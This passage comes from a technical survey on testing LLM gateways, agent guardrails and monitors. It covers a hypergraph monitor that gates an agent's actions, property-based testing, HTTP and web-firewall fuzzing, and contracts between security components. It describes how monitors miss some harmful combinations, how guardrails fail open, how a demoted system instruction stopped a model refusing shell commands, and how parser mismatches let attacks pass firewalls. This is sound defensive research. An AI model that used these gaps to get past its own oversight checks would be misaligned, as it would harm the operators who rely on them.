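| HarnessLens | 8 | 1 | 5 |
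| Safety check on every action | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hypergraph monitor | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Retesting leaves more failures because it reveals only the interactions that the test tasks trigger. Testing the updated bank assistant would reveal the failure only if Bob asked for BoA in one of the tasks.

With the monitor, at most 1.27% of the eligible pairs on any benchmark still led to a failure. Most pairs were harmless even without it, but it stopped 40 of the 43 failures. The monitor sent 20.1% to 33.6% of the agent's proposed actions to the safety checker, which added about 20 to 33 seconds to a task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action. It also needed 82 to 185 validation runs for each update, fewer than either retesting method.

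The safety checker applied the same criterion that the researchers used to count failures, so the experiment mainly tested whether the monitor called the checker at the right moment. A company would have to write the criterion itself, and would need to have thought of the limit on Bob's access beforehand. Even with a perfect checker, the monitor would miss any harmful combination that it never adds to the hypergraph.

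The researchers chose the three-step search distance using AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks on which they then reported results. On that benchmark, searching two steps left four failures, while searching three left two. Searching four steps also left two but raised the share of actions checked to 47.6%. The published results cover only pairs, so they do not show how many of the 18 three-way failures the monitor would have stopped, although those failures were a main reason for using a hypergraph.

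Zhang and colleagues report that the monitor preserves the agent's usefulness. The agent completed 54.5% to 63.3% of tasks with the monitor, slightly more than with the other safeguards, but they give no completion rate for an agent without any safeguard.

Skipping checks is worthwhile only if each check is slow or expensive. If a company can write its rule as a short piece of code, such as a list of who may use which account, it is practical to check every action. Bob's request for BoA would then fail regardless of what the agent had added to its prompt or memory, as long as the agent could not edit the list.

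## Property-based testing: checking a rule against many generated inputs

Covering arrays need a short list of values for every setting, but nobody can list all the conversations that a gateway may have to convert or check. In property-based testing, a developer instead states a rule that must always hold and describes what valid inputs look like. A library then generates many inputs and searches for one that breaks the rule.

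The method began with *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000), a tool for the programming language Haskell. One of its examples tests a function that reverses lists. Reversing two joined lists should give the same result as reversing each list and joining the results in the opposite order. If a developer forgets to swap the order when writing this rule, QuickCheck's first test finds a counterexample, the lists [2] and [−2, 1]. The function is correct, so the mistake is in the rule. When Claessen and Hughes tested a more complicated algorithm of their own, they again found mistakes only in the specification.

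Let *f* be the code, *P* the property and *pre* the conditions that a valid input meets. The developer wants to know whether, for every input *x*,

*pre*(*x*) ⇒ *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

The library checks only a sample, so it can find a violation but cannot prove that none exists. If a fraction *p* of generated inputs trigger a fault, *n* independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 100 inputs, the default in QuickCheck, a fault triggered by 1% of inputs goes undetected about 37% of the time, and one triggered by 0.1% about 90% of the time.

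### A round trip and its shortest failure

Hypothesis is the most popular library of this kind for Python. Its tutorial *The Encode/Decode invariant* tests run-length encoding, which replaces repeated characters with a character and a count. The string "110" becomes ("1", 2), ("0", 1). The property is that decoding reverses encoding:

*decode*(*encode*(*s*)) = *s*.

The test first fails on the empty string, which crashes the encoder. The tutorial fixes this, then deliberately deletes the line that resets the count when the character changes. Hypothesis then reports that "110" comes back as "1100". The count rises to 2 for the pair of ones and is still 2 when the encoder records the zero. No shorter string can fail, because the fault occurs only when two equal characters are followed by a different one.

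A random search often finds a long, messy failing input first, and the library then shrinks it. Andy Gill, an early user of QuickCheck, added shrinking with a function that lists smaller versions of a failing value, such as the branches of a tree. Hypothesis instead shrinks the random choices that produced the value. *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation* (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020) illustrates this with a program that crashes on lopsided trees. The generator makes a branch when it reads a 1 and a leaf when it reads a 0.

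| Step | Recorded choices | Branches in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| First failure found | 1101101100001101101001000 | 12 |
| Replace a long run with fewer zeros | 101101101001000 | 7 |
| Do the same again | 1011000 | 3 |
| Swap two choices | 1010100 | 3 |

After each change, Hypothesis runs the generator again and keeps the new tree only if the program still crashes. Every shrunk input is therefore one the generator could have produced. This would help with conversations, where a tool's result has to follow the call that requested it. A shrinker that deleted messages blindly could remove the call and leave the result, and the provider might then reject the request for a reason unrelated to the original failure.

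### Sequences of operations

The policy checks in DeepSeek Harness failed because of what had happened before an edit, so testing each edit on its own would not have been enough. Stateful testing generates whole sequences of operations. In Hypothesis' *Stateful tests*, the developer lists the operations, and the library chooses their order and arguments. The developer can also state an invariant, a condition the library checks after every step.

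An example in the Hypothesis documentation compares a database with a simple in-memory model of it. If someone removes the line that deletes values from the model, Hypothesis reports a short program that reproduces the disagreement by saving a value, deleting it, and then comparing the two stores. By default, Hypothesis tries 100 sequences of up to 50 steps.

Xia and colleagues' requirement that the policy decide before any edit executes could serve as an invariant. The operations would be proposing an edit, changing the policy plugin's mode and reapplying a plugin. A generated test might change the mode twice or reapply both plugins between edits, a sequence that a person choosing cases by hand could easily overlook. But Hypothesis runs the steps one after another, so it would not find LiteLLM's quota race unless the developer made "send five requests at once" a single operation.

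### When nobody knows the right answer

With a round trip or a model, the tester knows what the result should be, but for many programs nobody can supply the right answer for a generated input. Metamorphic testing instead checks whether the outputs for related inputs have the expected relationship. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of *x* can still check that sin(π − *x*) = sin *x*.

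*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes relations of this kind for vLLM and a similar program, SGLang. A reply should not depend on which other requests the program is handling, and streaming should not change it.

Similar relations apply to security. *Deriving Semantics-Aware Fuzzers from Web API Schemas* (Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo, 2021) describes a test in which one user creates a private resource and another tries to retrieve it. The tester doesn't need to know what the resource contains, only that the second user must not receive it.

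A guardrail should also give the same verdict when the same action appears in a different form. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) cites a study, ToolRosetta, that presented actions as either code calls or shell commands. On one benchmark, four of five specialised guards had false-alarm rates 21 to 47 percentage points higher for shell commands than for code calls.

Relations about meaning are harder to rely on. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports that a review of 1,024 papers yielded 191 relations for language tasks, such as "a paraphrase should get the same answer". The researchers implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that this approach caught 11% of failures that traditional tests missed, but that false alarms were unavoidable. A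 paraphrase can change the meaning slightly and make a different answer correct.

### LiteLLM's Bedrock tests and the rule behind them

The tests added with LiteLLM's Bedrock repair, which corrected the label on replies, show how a unit test pairs a specific input with an expected result. LiteLLM already had a test that passed a reply to the function responsible for the label, but that reply contained only tool calls and no text, so the function never contacted Bedrock and the test could not detect a wrong label. After an automated reviewer pointed this out, shivamrawat1 added two tests. One passes a request and expects the label INPUT, and the other passes a reply and expects OUTPUT.

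The general rule is that every non-empty text gets a label that matches the direction it is travelling. Checking this against a thousand generated texts would add little, because the function sets the label based on the direction, not the words.

A broader test could check that the same reply gets the same verdict whether or not it is streamed. This could have exposed the labelling fault because, according to shivamrawat1, streamed replies already carried the right label and only non-streamed replies were wrong. It could also have exposed LiteLLM's failure to run model-level guardrails on non-streamed replies, since they did run on streamed ones. The test would not have needed to mention labels or lists of guardrail names.

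The generator would still have to produce text that the output policy blocks, such as people's names, because random letters would pass on both routes and the test would find no difference between them. The tester would also have to compare verdicts on the complete text, because some streaming designs deliver part of a reply before blocking it.

### How many faults such tests find

Researchers often evaluate tests by making small changes to a program, called mutations, and counting how many the tests detect. Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, studied 426 programs that use Hypothesis and ran mutation tests on 40 projects. The average property-based test detected about 50 times as many mutations as the average unit test. Of the mutations detected, 76% were found within the first 20 inputs.

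The factor of 50 compares individual tests, and a property-based test usually runs its code many times and may cover more of the program, so it doesn't mean that a developer finds 50 times as many bugs for the same effort. Ravi and Coblenz also found that tests for exceptions, types and membership in a collection were over 19 times more effective than other property-based tests. That result may not apply well to guardrails, because when LiteLLM's checks were missing, it raised no exception and returned replies of the right type.

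For web services, a developer can derive some of the properties automatically. Many services publish a schema, a machine-readable description of the requests they accept and the responses they return. Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo's tool, Schemathesis, generates requests from the schema and checks the responses against it. They ran Schemathesis and seven other tools on sixteen open-source services, thirty times each. Schemathesis reported 755 defects in fourteen of the services. In each of those, it reported between 1.4 and 4.5 times as many defects as the next-best tool.

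The tool's developers did the evaluation themselves. Of the defects, 436 were status codes that the schema did not list, some of which need only a correction to the schema, and another 111 were internal server errors. On a gateway, Schemathesis could find crashes and malformed responses, but it would not detect a request that skips the masking guardrail, because the reply is still well-formed. To protect Ana's address, the company would have to add its own check of what reached the provider.

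Writing properties takes expertise, but language models can now do some of this work. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that read the code and documentation of 100 Python packages, proposed properties, ran the tests and reported likely bugs. It produced 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. The researchers reviewed 50 reports, drawn from the 80% that a model had scored highest, and judged 56% of those 50 valid. Of the 21 reports with a perfect score on a later rubric, 18 were valid.

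One bug gave every list the same fingerprint, because the code sorted the list in place and then used the sorting function's empty return value. This violated the property that different inputs should have different fingerprints. LiteLLM's option to skip text that Bedrock has already checked depends on the same property, since new text that shared a fingerprint with checked text would go unchecked.

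Naziri and colleagues ran that agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten larger programs, including databases, compilers and the two programs that run language models. They filed 180 bug reports. Maintainers had confirmed 109 and rejected three. Of the confirmed reports, 65 were new and 44 duplicated other people's reports. Crashes, uncaught exceptions and hangs accounted for 24 of the 180 reports. The other 156 described wrong results, which a test can detect only if it has a rule for what the result should be.

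The low rejection rate is largely due to filtering. In an earlier experiment, two of the researchers examined 30 raw failures from the agent's tests and found that only nine were real faults. For vLLM and SGLang, 36 of the 44 confirmed bugs were duplicates and eight were new.

### Format converters and policy checks

Little published work applies property-based tests to the software between applications and models. In *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) audited eleven format converters and found no property-based tests in any of them. They then built isloss, which checks whether a converter preserves the conversation.

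isloss translates the original and the converted message into a common representation, because formats use different names for the same things and a direct comparison would fail constantly. It then applies 27 rules that cover who said what, in which order, with what authority, and which tool result belongs to which call. The checker also records whether the target format could have carried the lost information and whether the converter gave a warning.

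The researchers ran six configurations of five converters, including LiteLLM, on requests built from 51 templates. Of 685 completed conversions, 127 (18.5%) silently lost or changed information about prompts, roles or tools that the target format could have preserved. The requests were synthetic, so the figure does not estimate how often this happens in real traffic.

In a separate test, an agent harness inserted a system instruction halfway through a conversation, telling the model to refuse any further shell commands. One converter deleted the instruction. LiteLLM kept the text but turned it into a user message with a note, which gave it less authority. Without the instruction, one Gemini model's refusals fell from 11 of 11 to none. With the instruction as a user message, refusals remained in five of the six combinations of model and position.

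LiteLLM's unit tests passed only if the role changed in this way. In the four best-tested projects, the altered output was the expected result in unit tests for 26 of 41 kinds of change. A developer who repaired one of those conversions would see a test fail and might undo the repair. A property-based test instead checks whether the converter preserves the conversation, regardless of what the converter produced when someone wrote the test.

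isloss has errors of its own. It detected 95 of 125 faults that the researchers planted and raised false alarms on two of 100 permitted changes. Human reviewers confirmed 31 of 54 suspected causes of loss as defects. By the time of publication, maintainers had fixed seven of the 26 problems that the researchers reported.

Shaw built and tested Oathpost, a policy system that can check an agent's tool calls at four places, such as inside the agent's code or at a network proxy. The policy should give the same decision at each place. Shaw added 1,360 generated cases to the suite's handwritten ones, and five of them exposed a defect that the handwritten cases had missed. When an argument was a very large whole number, the hook for coding agents did not check the call against the policy. By default, the system was set to fail open, so the hook did not stop the call and only increased a counter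 of missing evidence. When set to fail closed, the system refused the call without recording a decision.

Shaw also planted faults to check whether the tests would detect them. When a planted fault dropped an argument on its way to the policy, the final decision often stayed the same. In 97 of 217 such cases, the suite detected the fault only because it also compared the recorded request. Tests of a guardrail should likewise check both what the guardrail received and what it decided.

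*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) describes tests of seven properties of another agent control system, with 10,000 random inputs for each property. One property is that a higher level of trust never removes a permission. A 148-line reference program based on a formal specification supplies the expected decisions. These studies cover particular converters and control systems, and none tests whether a gateway's guardrails run on every route, retry and fallback.

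### What a passing test can miss

Faulty code can satisfy a weak property. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a test that checks only whether a sorting function's output is in order. A function that drops half the list can pass, so the test must also check that the output contains the same elements as the input. Round-trip tests can miss faults too, because an error in one direction can cancel an error in the other. If a converter writes the system message to the wrong field and the reverse converter reads from that same field, the message returns intact, but a real provider would not read it from there.

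Property-based tests can also miss failures because of the inputs their generator leaves out. A generator that produces only Chat Completions messages will never create the typed items of the Responses format, which LiteLLM's guardrails failed to read. Even valid inputs can be too easy. In one of Claessen and Hughes's experiments, the program passed every test, but over 95% of the cases that met the property's condition were trivial. A better generator cut that share to between 20% and 25%. Real traffic can help fill such gaps. *LLM-Rosetta* (2026) describes a converter library whose developers use experience from a gateway at Argonne National Laboratory to improve its tests.

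Simulated components hide faults at the boundary with the real ones. Both Bedrock tests replace the call to Amazon with a stand-in, so they show that LiteLLM chooses the right label, but not that Amazon accepts the message or that the customer's policy then blocks it. Naziri and colleagues found that real programs can also be hard to test, because testers can't observe enough of what they do. A gateway's reply, for example, doesn't show whether Ana's address reached the provider, so the tester needs a simulated provider that records what it receives.

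Guardrails that use a language model may give different verdicts on the same text. Suppose a guardrail gives a different verdict than usual in 2% of runs, independently each time. A test that compares its verdict with the usual one on 100 texts would fail about 87% of the time, even if the gateway's code had no bugs. Shrinking also becomes unreliable, because a smaller input may pass or fail by chance.

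*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) separates agent guarantees that are enforced relative to fixed judgements from those that limit risk under stated probabilistic assumptions. Testers can make a similar separation by first checking that the gateway obeys every verdict from a stand-in guardrail with fixed verdicts, then measuring the real guardrail's error rate over repeated runs. The stand-in must also sometimes time out and return malformed answers so that the test exercises the fail-open and fail-closed settings.

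## Protocol fuzzing: finding inputs that two parsers read differently

A property-based test needs a rule that every correct result obeys. Differential fuzzing uses a second program for comparison instead. A fuzzer, which generates large numbers of test inputs, sends each message to several implementations of the same protocol, and the tester looks for parsing discrepancies, where two implementations interpret the same message differently. BadHost was one such discrepancy, although an auditor found it by hand.

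Researchers have applied the method mostly to HTTP. A web request often passes through a cache, a load balancer and a firewall before it reaches the server, and each of them parses the request again.

### Nearly valid messages

Random bytes are a poor test of a parser because they usually break the syntax, so the program rejects them early and most of its code never runs (*SDLLMFuzz*, 2026). A fuzzer can avoid this by using a grammar, which defines the parts of a valid message and what each may contain. In HTTP, the parts are the first line, the headers and an optional body. The fuzzer builds a valid request from the grammar and makes small changes to it, such as repeating a header or inserting a character. Some parsers still accept the changed request, but they may interpret it differently from one another.

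Servers most often communicate with each other over HTTP/1.1, whose standards leave a lot of room for parsers to interpret the same message differently. The standards contain a formal grammar, but *The HTTP Garden* (Kallus, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2024) points out that the grammar binds only senders. With few exceptions, developers may decide how a receiver interprets a malformed message.

The most serious disagreements are about where a request ends. A sender can state the length of the body in a header, or split the body into chunks and give the length of each. Proxies often save time by forwarding many users' requests over one connection. If the proxy reads one request where the server reads two, the extra request bypasses the proxy's access rules. Security researchers call this request smuggling and have known of it since 2005. It can also match replies to the wrong requests, so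 that one user receives another's data. This is a failure of visibility, because the proxy inspects the hidden request only as part of a harmless request's body.

### T-Reqs and the HTTP Garden

Early work on smuggling concentrated on the two headers that determine the body's length. In *T-Reqs*, Jabiyev, Sprecher and colleagues (2021) presented a fuzzer that mutates every part of a request. They tested pairs drawn from ten popular proxies and servers and found a "laundry list" of new vulnerabilities, as co-author Kaan Onarlioglu told The Daily Swig. Several affected vendors adopted the tool for their own testing.

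Kallus and colleagues set out to remove several limits of T-Reqs. T-Reqs chose mutations without learning from earlier results, so it produced many repeats. It compared only the bodies of forwarded requests, using a separate parser that might not read them the way the proxy had. It also could not find faults that require several exchanges over one connection.

For the HTTP Garden, Kallus and colleagues assembled 32 origin servers (which produce the responses), twelve proxies and seven cloud services, including Cloudflare and Akamai.

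1. The fuzzer mutates a small set of starting requests. It can change single bytes, replace a part that the grammar names, or rearrange a sequence of requests.
2. Each origin server returns a record of the path, headers, body and version that it read. Each proxy forwards the request to an echo server, which returns the exact bytes it received.
3. The fuzzer tracks which code ran in some of the servers and keeps inputs that produce new behaviour for further mutation. It stops mutating an input once servers disagree about it, which avoids endless variants of one bug.
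4. Two filters remove harmless differences.
5. The fuzzer groups inputs that divide the servers in the same way, since they probably share a cause. A person then investigates each group.

The first filter keeps only "meaningful" discrepancies, those that aren't due to optional features in the standards. Before the run, a script probes each server for permitted quirks, such as support for a very old version of HTTP, and the comparison accounts for them.

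The other filter keeps "durable" discrepancies, which survive a proxy. Let *T*(*x*) be the message that proxy *T* forwards when it receives *x*, and *S*ᵢ(*x*) the way origin server *i* reads *x*. A discrepancy is durable if, for at least one proxy and one pair of servers in the collection,

*S*ᵢ(*T*(*x*)) ≠ *S*ⱼ(*T*(*x*)).

Many proxies clean up an odd message before forwarding it, which removes the ambiguity. If two servers still parse the forwarded message differently, the proxy's reading must differ from at least one of theirs. A person still has to determine whether an attacker could exploit the mismatch.

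Kallus and colleagues found 122 distinct discrepancies. Maintainers had patched 68 by publication, and the researchers considered 39 of the bugs exploitable. Some of the 122 were ordinary defects in one program, such as a crash in OpenBSD's web server, rather than composition failures.

Several of the bugs came from how servers parsed numbers. HTTP allows only digits in a length, but the standard number-parsing functions in C and Python also accept other notations. Servers that used those functions therefore accepted lengths that HTTP forbids, even though their developers hadn't intended it. Python 3.6 began accepting still more notations, so upgrading Python could introduce a new bug into a server. The maintainers of three Python servers, AIOHTTP, Gunicorn and Tornado, fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

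Another case shows how hard it is to block bad inputs one at a time. Node.js accepted a line ending that the standard forbids in chunked bodies, and Apache Traffic Server and services from Google and Akamai forwarded it. Node.js's developers fixed their parser. Google began stripping the part of the message where the problem arose, and Akamai began rejecting requests with the offending character in that part. Kallus and colleagues used the Garden again and found a way around both measures. Akamai promised a better patch, and Google had not replied when the paper appeared.

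HAProxy, a widely used proxy, already complied with the standard, but its maintainer changed how it forwards lengths to protect LiteSpeed, a server that misread some of them. Kallus and colleagues hold every party responsible for such faults, since a bug that is harmless today may become exploitable when someone releases a new server.

### Comparing every change a proxy makes

The other successor to T-Reqs, *Gudifu*, compares whole requests. Jabiyev, Gavazzi and colleagues (2024) ran six proxies for twelve hours and listed every change each one made to a request before forwarding it. They discarded changes that all the proxies made, grouped the rest by which proxies had made them, and examined the groups by hand, starting with the smallest.

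Gudifu could compare proxies only on requests that at least two of them forwarded, which were 45,633 of the roughly 6.7 million that at least one forwarded. It shared an input among the proxies only if the input had run new code and received a success response. It still found six types of disagreement about request bodies, while T-Reqs found two when the researchers ran it for the same time from equivalent starting requests.

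To confirm that a disagreement mattered, the researchers connected the programs in pairs and attacked them in a laboratory. In one test, they configured the front proxy to block an administration page and counted a bypass only if they received the page. To test for smuggling, they sent the suspect request followed by an ordinary one and checked whether the ordinary request received an error. Many pairs let the blocked page through, and several pairs with HAProxy in front allowed smuggling. In one pair, an attacker could make a cache store an error page and serve it to everyone who requested a legitimate page.

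One bypass would have been easy to miss because Apache Traffic Server removed an extra character from the path only after running its access check. Anyone who looked at the clean path in the forwarded request would have assumed that the check had used the same path.

HAProxy's developers made an emergency release, and Apache Traffic Server's developers also issued fixes. Both sets of flaws were rated critical. NGINX's developers said their parsing could be improved but took no immediate action. The other three vendors had not responded by publication.

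### Firewalls that misread the message

A web application firewall inspects incoming requests for known attacks, much as an input guardrail inspects prompts. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) tested five firewalls in front of seven web frameworks, including FastAPI, which LiteLLM's gateway runs on. The tests used default settings and a modified version of T-Reqs.

Every request contained a simple attack text that all the firewalls blocked in an ordinary message. The fuzzer left this text unchanged and altered only the structure around it, such as headers, field names and the separators between parts. If the attack got through, the cause was therefore the firewall's failure to read the message correctly, rather than its detection rules. LiteLLM's empty payloads similarly caused guardrails to miss email addresses that they could otherwise recognise.

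The researchers counted a bypass only if the framework also parsed the message and found the attack text in it. Firewalls let through many requests that they can't parse, so without this condition more than half of all mutated requests could have counted as bypasses. The researchers then reduced each bypass to the fewest changes that still worked, a process similar to shrinking.

The 373,670 requests produced 1,207 unique bypasses: 557 in JSON, 351 in multipart messages (the format web forms use to upload files) and 299 in XML. These totals count each pair of firewall and framework separately, so they can include the same weakness many times. The bypasses fall into 24 classes. Every framework parsed at least one attack that a firewall had missed. Amazon's firewall was the only one that no request bypassed, although the paper's abstract lists it among those bypassed.

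Google classed the report as high priority and paid a reward. Cloudflare confirmed the bypasses and said it was working on a fix. ModSecurity's developers and Microsoft also acknowledged them, and Microsoft was already replacing the affected rules with a newer set that addressed the problem.

Akhavani and colleagues also checked whether attackers can choose the format. They took password-reset forms from 100 popular websites and excluded about half for practical reasons. If a remaining form used the usual web-form format, they resubmitted it as a multipart message. More than 90% of these sites accepted both formats, though the sample was only a few dozen sites. A gateway that accepts Chat Completions, Responses and Anthropic Messages carries the same risk, because the caller can pick whichever format the guardrail parses worst.

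The main disagreements in these studies, and repairs for them, are:

| What the components disagree about | Typical cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Where the request ends | One parser accepts a length or line ending that the other does not | Accept only the standard's form |
| Which page the caller wants | One component tidies the path after the other has checked it | Tidy the path once, before the check |
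| Which site the caller wants | The Host header is malformed or appears more than once | Refuse the request |
| Where a part of the body begins | Only one component supports an old or rare feature of the format | Remove or refuse that feature before the filter runs |
| Which format the body uses | The filter relies on a label that the framework doesn't need | Refuse requests without a valid label |

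### Refusing, rewriting and comparing

Kallus and colleagues and the Gudifu team both urge developers to follow the standards strictly and reject any message that violates them. This would remove many discrepancies between parsers, but some customers depend on software that sends slightly faulty messages. According to the Gudifu paper, this is why major internet companies accept requests that break the rules unless a customer opts out. An operator can instead study its own traffic and allow only the patterns it finds, at the risk of blocking legitimate but unusual requests.

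Normalisation rewrites a message into one standard form before anything else reads it. Akhavani and colleagues built a normaliser for multipart messages that parses a request into a data structure with no place for invalid or obsolete parts, then writes a new message from that structure. It refuses any request it can't convert this way. Of 63 requests that had bypassed a firewall, the normaliser refused 55 and rewrote eight, and Cloudflare's firewall then blocked all eight.

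The normaliser also accepted valid messages from three software projects' test suites, but the researchers did not try it on live traffic, so how often it would break legitimate traffic is unknown. They also chose not to fuzz it, arguing that the firewall would catch whatever it let through. This argument is weak because the normaliser is another parser, and the firewall receives its rewritten messages, which the earlier tests may not have covered.

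*HTTP Request Synchronization Defeats Discrepancy Attacks* (Topcuoglu, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2025) proposes leaving the parsers unchanged and comparing their readings of every request. Each server adds a record of the address, host and body length it read. The next server compares this record with its own reading and ends the connection if they differ. A digital signature would not be enough, because two servers can read identical bytes differently. The researchers built versions for Apache, NGINX, HAProxy, Varnish and Cloudflare.

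A more drastic remedy is to stop using HTTP/1.1. PortSwigger's *HTTP/1.1 must die* argues that six years of fixing individual bugs have failed to end request smuggling and that HTTP/2 solves the problem. Topcuoglu and colleagues agree that newer versions prevent the basic form of smuggling, but parsers still read paths and hosts differently, and the added complexity has created new discrepancies. Most servers still support HTTP/1.1 for older clients.

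### The specification as a second reader

Differential fuzzing misses mistakes that every implementation shares, but a tester can check for such mistakes by comparing a program with the specification. *SemFuzz* (2026) used the written rules of internet standards to find a server that accepted a malformed header it should have rejected, which made request smuggling possible. A specification can also help a fuzzer reach code that blind mutation misses. On one file-transfer server, the method in *Language-Based Protocol Testing* (2025) ran 80.3% of the statements, compared with 69.6% for a leading mutation-based fuzzer, in less than 1% of the time that fuzzer took.

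*MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used conformance testing, not fuzzing, to compare the Model Context Protocol (MCP) with its official Python and TypeScript development kits, on which many tool servers depend. A program looked for rules in the specification that a kit did not enforce, then tested each suspected gap with an invalid message or sequence of messages. It confirmed 13 gaps in the Python kit and 19 in the TypeScript kit. In 17 cases, one kit enforced a rule about message structure that the other ignored, so a message that a Python program refuses may pass through a TypeScript one.

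Both kits had passed all 42 applicable checks in the protocol's official test suite, mainly because the suite sends valid messages. A test client built on the same kit may refuse to send invalid ones, so Sun and colleagues wrote a client without the kit and used it to test 32 public servers. All 32 accepted malformed web addresses in the information exchanged at the start of a session. But of the 21 servers that supported requests for data by address, 15 refused requests that contained a malformed one. Whether accepting a malformed address causes harm depends on what the application later does with it.

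### What carries over to LLM gateways

An LLM gateway receives its requests over HTTP, so the web findings apply to it directly. The choice of server also matters, since Kallus and colleagues reported no vulnerabilities in Uvicorn, which commonly runs FastAPI applications, but six in Gunicorn, another popular Python server.

Gateways also parse JSON, and the JSON standard recommends unique field names but doesn't require them. Two parsers can therefore read different values for the same name if an object repeats it. Liu and colleagues, who built the conversation checker isloss, cite a 2024 study comparing JSON parsers across programming languages.

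Replies need fuzzing as well as requests, because an output guardrail has to read them the same way the application will. Mu, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended differential fuzzing to server responses in *The Silent Danger in HTTP*. They tested 19 HTTP implementations and found 17 new vulnerabilities across requests and responses. Streamed model replies add another layer of parsing because they usually arrive as server-sent events, a text format in which a blank line ends each event. If a gateway and an application divided the stream differently, the guardrail could inspect different text from what the user sees.

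No published study appears to fuzz the HTTP or JSON handling of LLM gateways. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) compared ten third-party gateways with the model vendors' own services and found differences in how well they preserved long conversations, but it sent ordinary conversations, not mutated messages.

The closest fuzzing work targets the layer behind the middleware, the programs that run the models. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these programs, vLLM and SGLang. Its fuzzer, GRIEF, varies the timing and overlap of individually valid requests. It found 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which developers confirmed ten. In one, a user's answer contained a value from someone else's request because the two requests had wrongly shared stored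 data. In another, a single unusual request made other users wait over a thousand times longer for their first word.

GRIEF also has to separate faults from the normal variation in a model's output. It repeats a suspicious request under controlled conditions and finds the first token that differs. Let *y* be the original token there, *y*′ the new one and *L* the logarithm of the probability that the model gives each token in the repeat. GRIEF dismisses the difference if *y* is still among the most likely tokens and

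*L*(*y*′) − *L*(*y*) < ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. In that case the two tokens were almost tied, and rounding could have tipped the choice. A larger gap suggests that something other than the prompt affected the original answer.

A fuzzer for gateways would need a different way to decide whether a change is harmless, because a format converter is supposed to change the message, and a valid result can still differ in meaning, as it did when LiteLLM demoted a system instruction. One grammar also can't cover all the providers. OpenAI publishes a machine-readable specification of its interface, and a fuzzer could generate requests from it, but the specification does not define the correct translation into Gemini's format. The fuzzer would need rules like those in isloss to check the translation.

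The web remedies also cause more problems here. Providers keep adding fields and item types, so a gateway that rejects everything unfamiliar will block new features until its developers update it. A normaliser that drops optional parts could remove an image or an instruction that the model needs.

WAFFLED's central comparison does not require translation rules. A tester could put Ana's address into every text field that a provider's specification allows, one field at a time, and record what a stand-in guardrail and a stand-in provider each receive. If the address reaches the provider but not the guardrail, the test has found a fault, whatever formats the two use. This test would have exposed LiteLLM's empty payloads using only valid requests.

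## CONTINUITY: contracts for what each component must pass on

Fuzzing finds places where two components read a message differently, but only among the components and inputs that someone tests. Developers can also start from the design by writing down what each component requires and guarantees, then checking that the guarantees of upstream components meet the requirements of downstream ones. Computer scientists have used this method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, for decades.

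Suppose one component has the assumption *A*₁ and the guarantee *G*₁, and passes its output to another with *A*₂ and *G*₂. The developers of each have shown that

*A*₁ ⇒ *G*₁ and *A*₂ ⇒ *G*₂.

If *G*₁ ⇒ *A*₂ is also true, then *A*₁ ⇒ *G*₂ follows without analysing the two components together. Something outside the two components must still make *A*₁ true, and anything that handles the message between them must keep *G*₁ true.

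Such a check could have caught LiteLLM's empty payloads, but only if someone had thought to write down both the guardrail's need for all the text and the helper functions' short list of item types. A reviewer could then have seen that the helper functions did not meet the guardrail's need.

### The contract and four kinds of loss

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, apply this reasoning to agents whose actions pass through several security controls before they take effect. They treat the model as an adversary that may propose anything. Each component has a contract

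*C* = (*A*, *G*, *P*, *M*).

*A* and *G* are the component's assumptions and guarantees. *P* lists the fields it must leave unchanged, such as a payment amount. *M* lists the fields it may change, each with a rule that relates the new value to the old one.

The prototype has three components in a row. Its gateway is a policy check, not an LLM gateway.

| Component | What it needs | What it promises |
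|---|---|---|
| Memory | An authenticated starting permission, and authenticated records of the sources and the model's context | The context is preserved |
| Policy gateway | The memory component's promise | The action complies with current policy |
| Adapter | The policy gateway's promise | The action is in the form that the receiving system executes |

A component's promise counts only after a separate verifier has checked its work, so a faulty component can't meet the next component's requirements just by attaching a label. The operator also assigns each signing key to a specific component and contract in advance.

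Zheng and Yang describe four ways in which a fact needed for a security decision can go wrong between components.

| Loss | What happens | Example with a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | A component drops a fact that a later decision needs | The payment no longer carries a record that the amount came from a stranger's email |
| Amplification | The output carries more authority than the input and any explicit grant justify | Permission to draft a payment becomes permission to send it |
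| Rebinding | An approval becomes attached to a different person, value, tool or destination | An approval for one supplier covers a payment to another |
| Staleness or replay | A valid approval is used too late or too often | One approval pays the same invoice twice |

Truncation is the easiest to analyse. Let *D* be a later decision that depends on a field, and let *q* be a component that removes the field. There are then two messages *E* and *E*′ that differ only in that field, for which

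*q*(*E*) = *q*(*E*′) but *D*(*E*) ≠ *D*(*E*′).

The later component receives the same input in both cases. However well its developers wrote it, it will decide one case wrongly unless it refuses both or recovers the missing field from a trusted source.

*Staleness* can occur without any change to the message. In an example from *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), an agent prepares a software deployment, and then someone revokes the deployment's only approval. The software and its target have not changed, so a version check passes and the deployment goes ahead without authority. To prevent this, the paper requires a complete and current justification when the action takes effect. CONTINUITY has a similar check at its last step.

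### A payment to merchant 9

Suppose Ana's company lets an agent pay suppliers. In Zheng and Yang's example, a policy gateway approves a transfer of 5,000 from account 17 to "merchant 9", based on a verified invoice. "Merchant 9" is an alias, but the bank needs an actual account, so an adapter looks up the alias, replaces it with the account and signs the result.

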